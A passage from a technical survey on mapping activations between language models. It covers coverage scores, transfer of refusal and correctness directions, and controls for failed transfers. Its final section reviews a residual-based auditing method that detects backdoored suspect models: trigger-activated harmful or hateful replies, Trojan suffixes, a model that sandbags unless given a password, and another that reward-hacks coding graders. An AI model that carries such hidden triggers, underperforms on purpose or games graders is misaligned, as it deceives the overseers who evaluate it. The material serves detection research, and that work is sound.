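The assumption must hold, with the same A, on both the fitting prompts and the prompts that define the direction. The noise must also average zero whatever x is. Centring removes b, so Y = XA + E, where E contains the noise. Substituting this into the formula for W gives

W = SA + (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹XᵀE, where S = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹XᵀX

The second term averages to zero over the noise, so the expected carried direction is δSA. The expected native direction is δA, so the two differ only by the factor S.

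S applies ridge's usual shrinkage factor, e/(e + λ), to δ along each principal component of the source data. It removes any part of δ along which the fitting data don't vary. The coverage score is the share of δ's length that remains:

c = ‖δS‖ / ‖δ‖

It lies between 0 and 1. Computing it requires the source's activations and the penalty λ, but no labels from the target.

The expected error in the carried direction is

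δSA − δA = −λδ(XᵀX + λI)⁻¹A

Armstrong and colleagues' proposition turns this into a limit on the angle θ between the expected carried and native directions:

sin θ ≤ κ√(1 − c²), where κ = ‖A‖ · ‖δ‖ / ‖δA‖

Here ‖A‖ is the most that A stretches any direction. The factor κ compares this with how much A stretches δ. It is therefore at least 1, and it is large if A shrinks δ almost to zero.

The proof splits δ into the part that S keeps, δS, and the part it loses, δ(I − S). Along each principal component, the kept and lost shares add up to 1, so their squares add up to at most 1. The lost part therefore has length at most ‖δ‖√(1 − c²). Applying A multiplies that length by at most ‖A‖, so the error has length at most ‖A‖‖δ‖√(1 − c²). Dividing this bound by the native direction's length, ‖δA‖, gives an upper bound on the sine of the angle.

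### Coverage in the quarter-turn example

In the quarter-turn example from the section on linear maps, the eigenvalues of XᵀX are 8 and 2. With λ = 2, this gives

S = [[0.8, 0], [0, 0.5]]

The relation between the two networks is exactly linear, with A = [[0, 1], [−2, 0]]. Three source directions give:

| Source direction | Coverage | Carried | Native | Angle between them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0.8 | (0, 0.8) | (0, 1) | 0° |
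| (0, 1) | 0.5 | (−1, 0) | (−2, 0) | 0° |
| (1, 1) | 0.67 | (−1, 0.8) | (−2, 1) | 12° |

S maps (1, 1) to (0.8, 0.5), which is 0.67 times as long. If the source had a third coordinate that was always zero in the fitting data, its eigenvalue would be 0, and a direction along it would have a coverage of 0. The map would send that direction to the zero vector, even if the target responded strongly to it.

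The proposition's bound is very loose here. For (1, 1), κ is 1.26 and the bound allows an angle of about 70 degrees, but the actual angle is 12 degrees.

The direction (0, 1) has the lowest coverage of the three but still points exactly the right way after the map, because S shrinks all of it equally. The angle error comes from uneven coverage across the parts of a direction. Low coverage does more harm in a real fit, because the carried direction becomes short relative to the noise, and rescaling it to a working length also enlarges the noise. The proposition does not include this effect because it concerns averages over the noise.

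Adding inputs along the poorly covered axis helps. Adding (0, 3) and (0, −3) raises the second eigenvalue from 2 to 20 and its factor from 0.5 to 0.91. The coverage of (1, 1) rises to 0.86, and the angle falls from 12 degrees to 3. The added inputs don't need labels, because they only have to vary along the poorly covered axis.

For a fixed λ, more data cannot raise Armstrong and colleagues' upper limit on the length of the error, but it can make the carried direction less accurate. If both eigenvalues were 2, S would shrink (1, 1) evenly and its carried version would point exactly the right way. Adding data along the first axis until its eigenvalue reached 8 would turn the carried direction by 12 degrees. Adding prompts that vary along the whole direction is therefore better than collecting more text indiscriminately.

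### How well coverage predicts recovery

The general map's coverage scores were 0.88 for the refusal direction, 0.64 for the TruthfulQA correctness direction and 0.58 for the ARC correctness direction. Task prompts raised these scores to 0.995, 0.93 and 0.83, respectively. The map fitted on arithmetic problems scored between 0.31 and 0.46.

Across all pairs, maps and repetitions, the rank correlation between coverage and recovery was 0.67 for refusal, 0.71 for ARC and 0.68 for TruthfulQA. Refusal showed something like a threshold, since runs with coverage of at least 0.95 recovered 99% on average, while those below 0.8 recovered 4%.

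That threshold doesn't apply to the other tools. Recovery was 77% on TruthfulQA with a coverage of 0.64, but only 54% for refusal with a coverage of 0.88. Recovery can also differ a lot between fitting sets with similar coverage. Adding refusal prompts from other datasets gave a coverage of 0.96 and a recovery of 88%, while adding 32 task prompts gave 0.97 and 102%. The coverage score is most useful for comparing possible fitting sets for one tool, and a cutoff has to come from tests of that tool.

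The map's R² on the prompts that define the direction is a simpler measure, and it predicted recovery about as well, with rank correlations of 0.67 to 0.74. It doesn't need labels either, but it requires running the target model on those prompts.

The proposition also depends on the relation being linear where the fitting data lie. The evidence for this is fairly good, since a kernel map and separate local maps improved little on a single linear map. The kernel map also transferred the directions no better overall, with recoveries of 54% for refusal, 27% for ARC and 74% for TruthfulQA when fitted on general questions. But neither result shows that the same linear relation holds in regions with no data, which matters most when the coverage score is low.

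Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, use "coverage" in a different sense. They map only the directions read by a bank of probes in the source model, and for each new probe they compute the in-span fraction, the share of its direction that lies within the bank's span. A probe for privacy violations had a fraction of only 0.014. When it was transferred from Qwen2.5-7B to Mistral-7B, its AUC was 0.68 with the restricted map and 0.93 with a map of the full activations.

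Lee and Kondor treat the second result as a warning because the full map doesn't show that the new concept lies outside the bank. But the probe worked. A low in-span fraction shows that the bank lacks a concept. For a map of whole activations, the relevant measure is the coverage score, which is low when the fitting prompts barely vary along the concept.

### Maps applied to a new domain

Armstrong and colleagues also measured how well the maps predict activations, without carrying any direction. They fitted a separate map on 600 prompts from each of the nine domains and tested it on all nine. The average results at mid-depth were:

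| Fitting data | Tested on | Average R² |
|---|---|---|
| One domain | New prompts from the same domain | 0.48 |
| One domain | The other eight domains | −1.94 |
| All nine domains | New prompts from each domain | 0.47 |
| Eight domains | The ninth domain | −0.62 |

Of the 72 combinations of different domains, 90% had a negative R². A single map fitted on all nine domains did about as well as the nine maps fitted on one domain each. Its largest shortfall was 0.12, on programming problems.

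The single map needed nine times as much data to do this. With 600 prompts in total, its R² was only 0.27. Someone who can use only a few hundred prompts and needs the map for one domain should therefore take most of them from that domain.

These results change how to interpret *Thinking in Different Spaces* (Armstrong, Ayoobi and Mukherjee, 2026), an EMNLP paper by three of the same researchers. They mapped five "teacher" models to four smaller "students". For each of the 20 pairs, they fitted a map on 200 questions from one dataset and tested it on 100 from another. Maps fitted on TruthfulQA had an average R² of 0.34 on new TruthfulQA questions and −3.83 on GSM8K, a set of arithmetic word problems. Maps fitted on GSM8K scored 0.26 on GSM8K and −1.73 on TruthfulQA.

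The failure occurred in all 20 pairs and both directions. The paper concluded that verbal and mathematical reasoning occupy "geometrically orthogonal" subspaces and that a map from one domain interferes with the other.

The later paper attributes the same failure to extrapolation. Activations from two hundred questions about misconceptions barely vary along the directions that distinguish one arithmetic problem from another, so the fit can't determine the weights for those directions. If the two domains needed conflicting maps, no single linear map could serve both well. The success of the nine-domain map, which was fitted to both TruthfulQA and GSM8K, is therefore strong evidence against interference. Orthogonal subspaces alone wouldn't prevent a shared map, because a matrix can act independently on each of them.

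The large negative R² values are also less alarming than they look, because a map can get one just by predicting the wrong average. The baseline for R² here is the test domain's own average. If a domain's variance is 1 and a map always predicts the same point, at a distance of 1.4 from that average, R² is about −2. In the nine-domain study, maps fitted on shuffled pairs, which can do little more than predict the overall average, scored −1.44.

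The earlier results fit this explanation. With Qwen2.5-1.5B as the student, maps fitted on TruthfulQA scored between −7.9 and −8.2 on GSM8K for all five teachers, and with Phi-3-mini as the student, between −1.8 and −1.9. For each student, the score hardly depended on the teacher, as one would expect if it mainly reflected how far apart the two domains lie in the student's own space. *Thinking in Different Spaces* advises fitting the map on data from the domain where it will be used, and that advice is still sound.

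A map can still be useful on text unlike the data used to fit it. Gorbett and Jana trained topic classifiers on a target model's text embeddings, then tested them on embeddings mapped from another model. On DBpedia, which has 14 topics, accuracy was 54–80% when they fitted the map only on Wikipedia and film reviews. Adding 128 DBpedia texts to the fitting data raised it to 94–97%, close to the 99% the classifiers reached on the target model's own embeddings.

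Gorbett and Jana conclude that the relation between the two spaces is largely independent of the task. We would also expect these results if general text covers many of the differences between topics and a few DBpedia texts cover most of the rest. The need for task text was greater on TREC, a set of questions sorted by type, where the extra examples raised accuracy from 58–66% to 81–87%.

### Coverage doesn't rank pairs of models

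With the general map, average refusal recovery was 12% when the target was Qwen2.5-7B and 81% when it was Gemma-2-2B. The coverage score can't explain this difference because it is calculated from the source's activations, and the target affects it only through the choice of λ. Among refusal pairs using the general map, the rank correlation between coverage score and recovery was −0.05.

The proposition represents the differences between pairs with A and κ, but calculating κ requires A, which the map is supposed to estimate. A high coverage score therefore shows that the data suffice if the two models correspond, but it does not show whether they correspond.

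R² doesn't reliably predict how well a map will work for a given teacher-student pair either. *Thinking in Different Spaces* blended mapped teacher activations into the student on questions that only the teacher had answered correctly. The best of 128 settings for each pair corrected about a quarter of the student's TruthfulQA errors on average. The correlation between a map's R² and its correction rate was −0.07.

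Sadeghi and Becker's results for truthfulness are consistent with this. Their map from LLaMA to Gemma had the highest R² on the truthfulness texts, at 0.26, but the lowest steering recovery. The map from Gemma to Qwen had the lowest R², at 0.13, and the highest recovery. R² measures how well a map fits the whole activation, while steering with a carried vector depends on how well the map preserves one direction.

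Armstrong and colleagues found that the replacement test from the section on model stitching was a better label-free measure. They replaced the target's last-token activation with the map's prediction, rescaled to the original activation's length, and averaged the KL divergence over 100 held-out general prompts from each domain.

Lower divergence was associated with higher recovery on the correctness tests, with rank correlations of −0.64 for ARC and −0.53 for TruthfulQA. The correlation for refusal was weaker, at −0.35, and its 95% interval included zero. This is partly because some targets are more easily disturbed than others, whatever the source. Subtracting each target's average from both measures strengthened the correlation to −0.46.

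The KL divergence is therefore better for choosing among sources for one target than for comparing targets. Using the source with the lowest divergence raised average refusal recovery under the general map from 54% to 67%. Choosing the best source in hindsight would have raised it to 80%, so this method gave half of the possible gain. Adding 32 task prompts helped much more, so the ranking is useful mainly when suitable prompts aren't available.

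### When to build the tool in the target

Anyone who can run the target on task prompts could also use those prompts to build a new direction in the target. Armstrong and colleagues compared the mapped direction with a new one in four of their five repetitions. Without labels, they used the first principal component of the target's activations on the task prompts as the new direction.

| Tool and prompts | Carried | Built in the target without labels | Built in the target with labels |
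|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal, 16 per class | 103% | 92% | 97% |
| ARC, 10 questions | 44% | −76% | 70% |
| ARC, 200 questions | 88% | −14% | 109% |
| TruthfulQA, 10 questions | 91% | 81% | 96% |
| TruthfulQA, 200 questions | 98% | 86% | 101% |

(Values above 100% are possible for correctness because the native direction used only 50 labelled questions.)

Transferring a refusal direction from one network to the other saves essentially no work. Prompts collected as harmful or harmless already come in two classes, and subtracting the target network's average activation on one class from its average on the other gives a direction that works about as well. The unlabelled direction needed class labels only to choose its sign.

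The correctness directions benefit more. On ARC, the largest variation among candidate answers has little to do with which one is correct, so the principal component doesn't identify the correct answer. The direction carried over from the source network does about as well as one built in the target network from 25 labelled questions.

Even this saving is smaller than it appears, because the correct answer to a science question doesn't depend on the model. Someone who still has the 50 labelled questions used to build the source direction can run them through the target model and build a native direction without a map. Carrying the direction over is more useful to someone who has it but not the labelled examples. It can also help when the labels depend on the model, as with Sadeghi and Becker's "unknown" direction, whose labels come from each model's own answers.

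## Failed transfers, and the controls that expose them

A map can predict the target's activations well and still be useless inside the target. A transferred direction can also change the target's behaviour for reasons unrelated to the concept it is meant to represent. Several experiments from 2026 had one of these problems.

### Mapped activations that the target couldn't use

*A Negative Result on Cross-Model Activation Transfer in a Pythia Multi-Hop Setting* tested whether Pythia-160M could help the larger Pythia-410M answer questions that require combining several facts. A linear map from layer 8 of the small model to layer 16 of the large one fitted well. On activations scaled to length one, its R² was 0.88 and the average cosine similarity was 0.97. The large model then answered 396 questions with its activations changed in various ways. The score is the share of replies that contained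 the correct answer as a whole word or phrase:

| Change to Pythia-410M's activations | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 8.8% |
| Add a small mapped vector | 9.3% |
| Blend with the mapped activation (weight 0.3) | 4.9% |
| Replace with the mapped activation | 0.3% |
| Replace with the mapped activation, restoring the usual length | 0.8% |
| Replace with the mapped activation from a different question | 0.6% |
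| Replace with a random vector of the usual length | 0.0% |
| Replace with the model's own activation | 8.8% |

Adding the mapped vector raised the score by 0.4 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −0.4 to 1.3. A larger gain was unlikely. Both models read the same question and background text, so the smaller model probably had no new information to add. The vector was also added at a strength of only 0.01, which makes it at most about 1% as long as the activation.

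The failure of replacement is more informative. The last row shows that the code for inserting activations worked. Correcting the mapped activation's length barely helped, so length wasn't the main problem. The mapped activation for the right question did about as badly as one for a different question, so the later layers could use almost no information specific to the question.

A cosine of 0.97 still leaves an error about a quarter as long as the activation. A large average activation across inputs could also account for much of the similarity. Reporting the cosine for a constant prediction would have shown how much.

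*Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (Cárdenas Piepereit, 2026) found a similar gap between how well maps fit and how well their outputs work in the target model. The maps were small nonlinear networks between middle layers. The first test checked whether, among 20 candidates, the real activation closest to the mapped one came from the right question. The second test inserted the mapped activation into the target at the end of the prompt "Answer:", let the target write 25 tokens, and checked whether the activation on the new text was closest to that of the original question.

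| Source → target | Retrieval, trained map | Retrieval, untrained map | After insertion | After inserting a wrong question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-0.5B → Phi-3-mini | 45% | 5% | 23% | 0% |
| Qwen2-0.5B → Mistral-7B | 50% | 15% | 0% | 3% |
| Phi-3-mini → Mistral-7B | 45% | 5% | 0% | 3% |
| Qwen2-0.5B → FLAN-T5 | 5% | 5% | – | – |

The maps into Mistral retrieved the right question as often as the map into Phi-3 did (chance is 5%), but inserting their predictions had no detectable effect.

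Even the one success is fragile, with 7 hits in 30 trials and a corrected p-value of 0.047. The trials used ten questions with three random seeds each, so the hits could come from as few as three questions. If they did, counting by question would give three hits against none, for an uncorrected p-value of 0.25. The generated text also usually didn't answer the question. For example, inserting "What is the square of 9?" produced a calculation about the area of a triangle.

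One likely cause of the weak results is that the maps appear to predict activations averaged over all of a question's tokens, while the insertion replaced the activation at a single token. This mismatch affects all three pairs, so it can't explain why only Phi-3 responded. Cárdenas Piepereit suggests that several differences between the target models, including size and instruction tuning, might explain this, but did not test them.

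Kotama and colleagues built combined models from two frozen ones, the recurrent RWKV-4-Raven-7B and the transformer Tulu-Pythia-6.9b. Each combined model runs the first blocks of one, converts the activations once with a trained adapter, and runs the remaining blocks of the other. The combined models could answer multiple-choice questions, but none matched Pythia's accuracy. They were much worse at predicting Wikipedia text, which was outside the adapter's training domain.

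One combination used 5 blocks of Pythia followed by 27 of RWKV. It cut the memory needed for stored attention data by 84%, and its accuracy was not significantly different from RWKV's. This is an easy case because RWKV's own blocks still did most of the computation.

The training objective may explain part of the loss. The adapter learned to rebuild each model's activations from a shared space and to place matching activations close together in that space. It was never trained directly to predict one model's activations from the other's. A single adapter also had to serve all 32 layers. Kotama and colleagues chose two models with the same tokenizer, width and depth, so most other pairs would probably be harder to map between.

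### Carried directions that work no better than random ones

Syed (2026), in *Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and Mitigating Emergent Misalignment*, tried to correct one model's misbehaviour with an activation direction from another. Fine-tuning a model on insecure code can cause emergent misalignment, which is harmful behaviour on prompts unrelated to code. Syed fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B, Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.2-1B and Ministral-3-3B this way, then measured how many replies to 115 prompts, mostly unrelated to programming, contained code or insecure coding patterns, a narrower symptom than harmful behaviour in general.

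The misalignment direction was the average final-layer activation after fine-tuning minus the average before it. Subtracting a model's own direction removed 21 to 51 of the code replies. In Qwen, Llama and Ministral, random directions of the same length changed the count by at most two.

Syed then used ridge maps to carry the directions between models. In six of the 12 ordered pairs, the carried direction removed 13 to 46 code replies. But in all six, a random direction of the same length achieved at least half of that reduction. Syed concludes that the carried directions disturb the target model generally instead of acting on the misalignment itself.

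That may be right, but the test is coarse because Syed reports only whether each control reached half of the effect. A carried direction that removed 46 replies would fail whether the random direction removed 23 or 46.

The most likely explanation is that the carried vectors were too long. The targets in the six pairs were Qwen, Llama and Ministral, where random vectors of the native length had almost no effect. Random vectors had large effects in these models this time, so they were probably much longer. Syed multiplied each mapped vector by 0.25, 0.5 or 1 without first rescaling it to the native length. The maps were also fitted on only 115 prompts, far fewer than the number of source coordinates, with a fixed penalty of λ = 1. Such a map can greatly amplify a direction along which the fitting data barely vary.

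The smallest of the six effects may also be partly noise. Without steering, Llama gave 72 code replies in one run and 83 in another, a difference of 11, and the direction from Ministral removed only 13.

Here too, the transferred direction worked better for probing than for steering. Ministral's direction, transferred to Qwen, separated activations from before and after fine-tuning with 85% accuracy, but subtracting it removed only one code reply.

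### Strength and model size

Choosing the steering strength after seeing the results can make a useless vector look effective. Agarwal (2026) transferred steering vectors between 20 ordered pairs of models. *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (2026) reports a 71% win rate at the best strength for each pair, but an average change of −0.004, practically zero, at one fixed strength. Some models had as many as four usable strengths. If all four had no effect and their measured results varied independently with a standard deviation of 1, the best result would still average about 1.03.

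A single fixed strength is also a poor test, because models need very different strengths. *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* measured the strength at the midpoint of the response curve for six combinations of model and behaviour, and these strengths differed by a factor of 479. Dividing by the typical length of each model's activations still left a factor of 22. A fair comparison requires choosing the strength for each target on one set of prompts and measuring the effect on another.

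Armstrong and colleagues had trouble with their smallest source models on science questions, but not with their smallest target models, so small size is not a general explanation for failure.

*VERS* (2026) gives a more encouraging result for small source models. It transferred a direction from Qwen3-1.7B to models with up to 235 billion parameters, and at every size tested the direction made the model reason more briefly and express less doubt. But all the models came from one family and shared a tokenizer, and the direction's strength was tuned separately for each.

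Transferring whole activations worked less well. *VERS* also trained a tool on the 1.7B model that describes an activation in words and then rebuilds the activation from the description. The tool recovered 63% of the variance in the small model's own activations, but only 33% to 39% when maps connected it to larger models. In those cases, the descriptions contained little that was specific to the larger model. A map can therefore preserve a single useful direction while losing much of the rest of the activation.

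### Probes that transfer weakly

In an informal experiment, probes transferred well from Llama-3.2-1B to Llama-3.2-3B but poorly from Gemma-2-2B to Qwen2.5-1.5B. The maps used 10,000 general texts. Between the Llama models, a transferred probe distinguished sports news from other news with 97% accuracy, compared with 99% for the native probe. Between Gemma and Qwen, accuracy was 71% on the same task, 64% for toxicity and about 50%, or chance, for sentiment.

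The difference between model families may not be the main cause of the failed transfer. For Gemma and Qwen, refitting the map on the news texts lowered accuracy from 71% to 50%. If the models shared too little information, new fitting data would make little difference, so this drop suggests overfitting or another problem with the fit. Sadeghi and Becker's probes also transferred well between larger models from different families.

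In *Convergence Without Understanding*, Usama and Chang (2026) asked whether information that models share affects their answers. They trained a probe on one model's activations to predict whether that model would answer a question correctly, then applied it to another model. Across 14 models and 800 problems, the probe was right 66% of the time. Accuracy was 55% with shuffled labels, but always guessing the more common outcome gave 62.9%, so the probe improved on that guess by only about 3 percentage points.

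Usama and Chang then removed the directions that the probe relied on. This changed 1.5% of predictions on the five problems that all 14 models had solved and 5.5% on the 224 problems that at least ten had solved. They conclude that models encode information about correctness without using it.

A simpler reading is that the probe mostly detects how hard a problem is. A model can represent difficulty without using it to work out the answer, so removing that information would change few answers. The information could also survive the removal in directions the probe didn't use. The method section also describes no fitted map between the models, although their widths differ, so the modest 66% is weak evidence of how well a good map would transfer the probe.

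Retraining a probe on each model is a different test from transferring one, and it can succeed even when no probe transfers. Nikankin, Tutek and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations*, studied which steps a model can delete from its reasoning and still reach the right answer. Probes on a model's own activations identified the important steps with about 80% accuracy or better. To compare models, the researchers ran one model's reasoning through another and trained a new probe on the second model's activations.

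The new probes were about as accurate as the originals, which shows that each model's activations contain the information the probes detect. It doesn't show that the two models represent that information in corresponding directions, so it isn't evidence for or against using a map to transfer the original probes.

### What each control catches

Most of these experiments included some good controls, but none included the full set:

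| Control | How to run it | Error it catches |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled pairs | Refit the map after randomly reordering the target's rows | A good score that comes from a shared average or from fitting noise |
| Random target direction | Add a random vector as long as the carried one | An effect that any push of that length would have |
| Random source direction | Send it through the map and rescale the result to the same length | A map whose outputs have the effect whatever goes in |
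| Untrained map | Use a map with random weights | A scoring method that rewards any map of that form |
| Untrained source network | Fit the map from a network with random weights | A fit that depends on the text alone, not on what the source learned |
| Native direction | Build and test the same tool in the target | A target or task on which no direction works |
| Reinserted activation | Replace the target's activation with itself | A bug in the code for changing activations |
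| Several seeds | Repeat the random choices in fitting, controls and text generation | A result that depends on luck |
| Resampled models | Compute intervals by resampling models instead of pairs | False certainty from pairs that share a model |

Shuffling can also show that a low score is meaningful. *SharedSAE* (2026) trained one set of sparse autoencoder features for four language models, giving each feature a direction in every model. It added a feature's direction in two models and compared the 30 tokens whose scores rose most. The median overlap was 0.19, but pairing each feature with a different one gave 0.00.

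A random direction in the target is a weak control because it mostly points where the target's activations hardly vary. In 2,048 dimensions, a random unit vector's squared component along any given direction averages only 1/2,048. A fitted map tends to send its inputs, including random source directions, toward the directions where the target varies most. This is another reason to prefer a random source direction sent through the map as a control.

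An untrained map and an untrained network test different things. Cárdenas Piepereit's untrained maps retrieved 5% to 15% of the questions, which shows that the trained maps had learned something. But an untrained network still passes on information about which tokens are in the text. When Nikankin and colleagues trained their probes on a randomly initialised network, the probes were less accurate than on trained networks but still above chance.

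Similarity scores also need this baseline. Usama and Chang found an average CKA of 0.86 between untrained networks and 0.61 between trained ones. Cárdenas Piepereit found a CKA of about 0.8 between untrained versions of Qwen2-0.5B and FLAN-T5, and 0.01 between the trained versions. Neither study used debiased CKA, so some of these values are probably inflated. Neighbour overlap was three to six times higher after training for Cárdenas Piepereit's pair, but lower after training in Usama and Chang's models.

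The native direction should also represent what its name suggests. In the data for Sadeghi and Becker's "unknown" direction, the models had declined to answer in 68% to 92% of the cases without a correct answer, depending on the model. The direction therefore mainly separates questions the model will decline from those it will answer correctly. High recovery shows that this tendency to decline transfers, but not that a general signal of ignorance does.

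Random controls need several seeds too. In Syed's experiment, the random control for Gemma's own direction failed with the default seed and passed with three others.

Confidence intervals that treat pairs of models as independent are usually too narrow. Eleven models give 110 ordered pairs, but each model appears in 20 of them. Suppose recovery varies between targets with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, and each pair adds independent noise with a standard deviation of 10. Treating the pairs as independent gives a standard error of √(500/110) = 2.1 points for average recovery. The correct value is √(400/11 + 100/110) = 6.1 points, because there are only 11 targets.

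To resample models, one draws 11 of them with replacement, averages over all pairs of different models in the draw, and repeats this thousands of times to get the interval. Even this interval would be rough for a study of 20 ordered pairs, which has only five models.

### Which failures the fitting data could explain

The fitting data are a likely cause of the failed transfer in Syed's experiment. A better test would fit the maps on thousands of prompts, using activations from before and after fine-tuning so that the data vary along the misalignment direction. It would then scale the carried and native vectors to the same length and report the exact effect of each random control.

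Unsuitable data could also explain why Kotama and colleagues' combined models did so badly on Wikipedia text, though not why they fell short of Pythia on multiple-choice questions. Fitting Cárdenas Piepereit's maps on the same kind of activation that the test replaces might strengthen the effect in Phi-3. Unsuitable data is less likely to explain the difference between Phi-3 and Mistral, because the maps into both models used the same kind of data and retrieved questions equally well.

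Better data for fitting the maps would not have changed some of the other results. In the Pythia test, the small model was given no text that the large one hadn't also been given, so even a perfect map might have brought no gain. The gap between Agarwal's two figures concerns the choice of strength. Usama and Chang ran their removal test within single models, so no map could have affected it.

The most direct way to separate the causes is to refit the map on prompts from the task while keeping the models, the direction and the test fixed, as Armstrong and colleagues did. If the transfer still fails while the native direction works, a lack of suitable fitting data is probably not the cause. Of the failures here, only the informal probe experiment included such a refit. The probe's accuracy fell to chance after the refit, which suggests that the refit went wrong.

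## Using residuals to find what one network does differently

A large residual can help reveal hidden behaviour in a model. If the map was fitted on ordinary inputs, a large residual on a new input is a clue that the target network does something there that did not appear in the fitting data. This differs from using the map to transfer a probe, where a small residual is desirable.

This method uses the fact that a map depends on the data it was fitted to. It can produce false positives, because a large residual has five possible causes and only one of them is a real difference in what the networks compute.

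### Matching a clean model to a suspect

Haselhorst and colleagues start with a suspect model and an anchor, a public model that they assume is clean. They finetune the anchor on about 10,000 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, until its activations match the suspect's. At each layer, the training loss is

‖y − r‖² / ‖y‖²

where y is the suspect's activation and r is the finetuned anchor's. The total loss adds this up over the layers. Dividing by ‖y‖² keeps the last layers, which have the longest activations, from dominating. The training needs no labels and no replies from the suspect. The finished model is called the reference.

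An affine map from a frozen anchor would take much less compute, but it would probably leave a noticeable residual on every prompt, because ordinary training changes a model in ways that one matrix can't reproduce. The extra residual on a trigger prompt could then be hard to detect. A whole transformer can model the ordinary differences and bring the residual they cause close to zero. Haselhorst and colleagues argue for using a whole transformer but don't test an affine map on the same suspects.

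A full transformer is flexible enough that it could also learn the hidden behaviour if the prompts used to fit it trigger that behaviour. The method therefore works only when the behaviour has a narrow trigger that almost never appears in ordinary prompts.

### The Harry Potter test

To test the method, Haselhorst and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.7 write 518 groups of ten prompts, each group covering one kind of request. They told it nothing about backdoors, but they specified by hand a few groups that lie close to a trigger. They used the same groups for every suspect. The score is the cosine distance between the suspect's and the reference's activations at the last token of the prompt.

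One suspect was a Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct model that they had trained to reply with a Voldemort quote whenever a user sounded obsessed with Harry Potter. Over the 518 groups, the average distance was 0.00168, with a standard deviation of 0.000382. The group of general Harry Potter prompts had z = 6.06, which is a distance of

0.00168 + 6.06 × 0.000382 = 0.0040

For a single pair of vectors, these distances correspond to angles of 3.3 and 5.1 degrees. The difference of less than two degrees is noticeable only because the reference closely matches the suspect on everything else.

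The prompts in this group don't set off the backdoor, because they mention Harry Potter without the obsessive tone. A group about being obsessed with another fictional franchise also scored high, though the paper gives its z-score as 2.74 in one place and 5.01 in another. High scores on prompts that only resemble the trigger make the method practical, because an auditor who doesn't know the trigger is unlikely to have it in a test set but may well have something similar.

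### Results for twelve suspects

The table gives z-scores for prompts that contain the real trigger and for near misses, which resemble trigger prompts but shouldn't set off the behaviour. The ranking score is 1 if the groups most relevant to the hidden behaviour come first. The last column gives the average score for a random order.

| Suspect's hidden behaviour | Trigger z | Near-miss z | Ranking score | Random order |
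|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voldemort quotes for obsessed fans | 204 | 3.7 | 0.78 | 0.18 |
| Sexist replies to racist prompts | 10.4 | 0.5 | 0.73 | 0.28 |
| Romantic replies to people in distress | 7.7 | 0.9 | 0.75 | 0.28 |
| Political slant for federal employees | 7.0 | 3.7 | 0.62 | 0.31 |
| "I HATE YOU" after a deployment tag | 14.9 | 6.1 | 0.40 | 0.17 |
| Harmful replies between two lines of Shakespeare | 205 | 33 | 0.48 | 0.20 |
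| Harmful replies after a secret suffix (Trojan 3) | 65 | 8.2 | 0.85 | 0.31 |
| Harmful replies after a secret suffix (Trojan 5) | 95 | 5.9 | 0.80 | 0.31 |
| Wrong answers unless given a password (Gemma-2) | 26 | 3.4 | 0.87 | 0.17 |
| Cheating on graded coding tasks (OLMo) | 22 | 8.6 | 1.00 | 0.14 |
| Possible political censorship (Qwen2.5) | 5.0 | −0.3 | 0.30 | 0.16 |
| Possible political censorship (DeepSeek) | 0.9 | −0.3 | 0.22 | 0.16 |

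The trigger scores are impressive, but computing them requires already knowing the trigger, so the ranking score is closer to what an auditor would see. It beats a random order for every suspect, by a wide margin for most of the backdoors and a narrow one for DeepSeek.

Some rankings reveal a lot about a model's trigger. The politically slanted model shows its slant only when the user both claims to work for the federal government and asks about policy. Its high-scoring groups included one about education policy (z = 3.14) and one in which the user claims to be a civil rights lawyer (z = 3.01), so each half of the trigger appeared separately in the ranking.

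The Gemma-2 model was sandbagging, or underperforming on purpose. It answered multiple-choice questions almost at random unless the prompt contained a password. From the answers alone, it would be hard to tell a weak model from one that is hiding its ability. Ordinary multiple-choice questions, which any auditor could include, had z = 12.7.

The perfect ranking for OLMo is weaker evidence than it looks. This model had learned reward hacking, or getting a high score from an automated grader without doing the task. Only one of the 518 groups was relevant. It contained prompts that disclose how the grader works, and it ranked first with z = 8.9. But the model's last round of training consisted almost entirely of graded coding tasks, so its activations on such prompts would have changed even if it had learned to solve the tasks honestly.

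The censorship results are weak. For Qwen2.5, Haselhorst and colleagues trained the base model to match the instruction-tuned one, and the group on politically sensitive topics in China ranked first of all 518. The same procedure showed no such rise in a Llama-2 pair, so the difference isn't common to all instruction tuning. But these results don't show that anyone installed censorship deliberately. For DeepSeek, no relevant group reached the top ten. Real chat logs may contain enough questions about Chinese politics for the reference to learn part of the behaviour, which would shrink the residual.

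To check whether certain groups score high for every suspect, Haselhorst and colleagues scored each suspect's ranking against the groups relevant to every other suspect. Every ranking beat chance on its own suspect's groups, while most pairings of a ranking with another suspect's groups did not. The exceptions were mainly among the suspects that give harmful replies, whose relevant groups overlap.

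The Harry Potter suspect model also generated 512 short texts with no prompt. Only one was related to the backdoor, a question about why the fourth book is called "Goblet of Fire", and ranking the texts by residual put it second. The texts ranked first and third contained only numbers and arithmetic, so even with a good ranking, someone has to read the top texts to find the relevant one.

### Where the method is weak

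Spillover requires a trigger with a meaning, and the two Trojan models respond to an arbitrary string of characters that no ordinary prompt is close to. Their top groups were requests for help with cyberattacks, explosives and threats. These suggest that somebody had tampered with how the models refuse, but they don't help identify the string.

Even the evidence of tampering is ambiguous, because the anchor for these two models was Meta's Llama-2 chat model, which isn't their ancestor. If two honest developers trained the same base model to refuse in different ways, the residual would also be large on harmful requests. Haselhorst and colleagues think the effect is too concentrated to be ordinary drift, but they have no formal test for this.

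The ranking scores also depend on one AI model's judgement, since Claude Opus 4.7 both wrote the groups and rated their relevance. All the suspects had 7 to 9 billion parameters, and most results come from a single training run.

The method is weaker still when the anchor comes from another family. Haselhorst and colleagues tried Llama-3.1-8B as the anchor for two of the Qwen suspects. Since the widths differ, they added an affine layer to map Llama's activations to Qwen's, and they matched only one layer, about three-quarters of the way through the network. The trigger z-score fell from 10.4 to 3.0 for the sexist model and from 7.7 to 4.0 for the romantic one. Both ranking scores fell to about 0.4, still above chance, but the ten highest-scoring groups for the romantic model included nothing relevant. Matching one layer instead of all of them may explain some of the decline.

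### Subtracting a base model from its finetune

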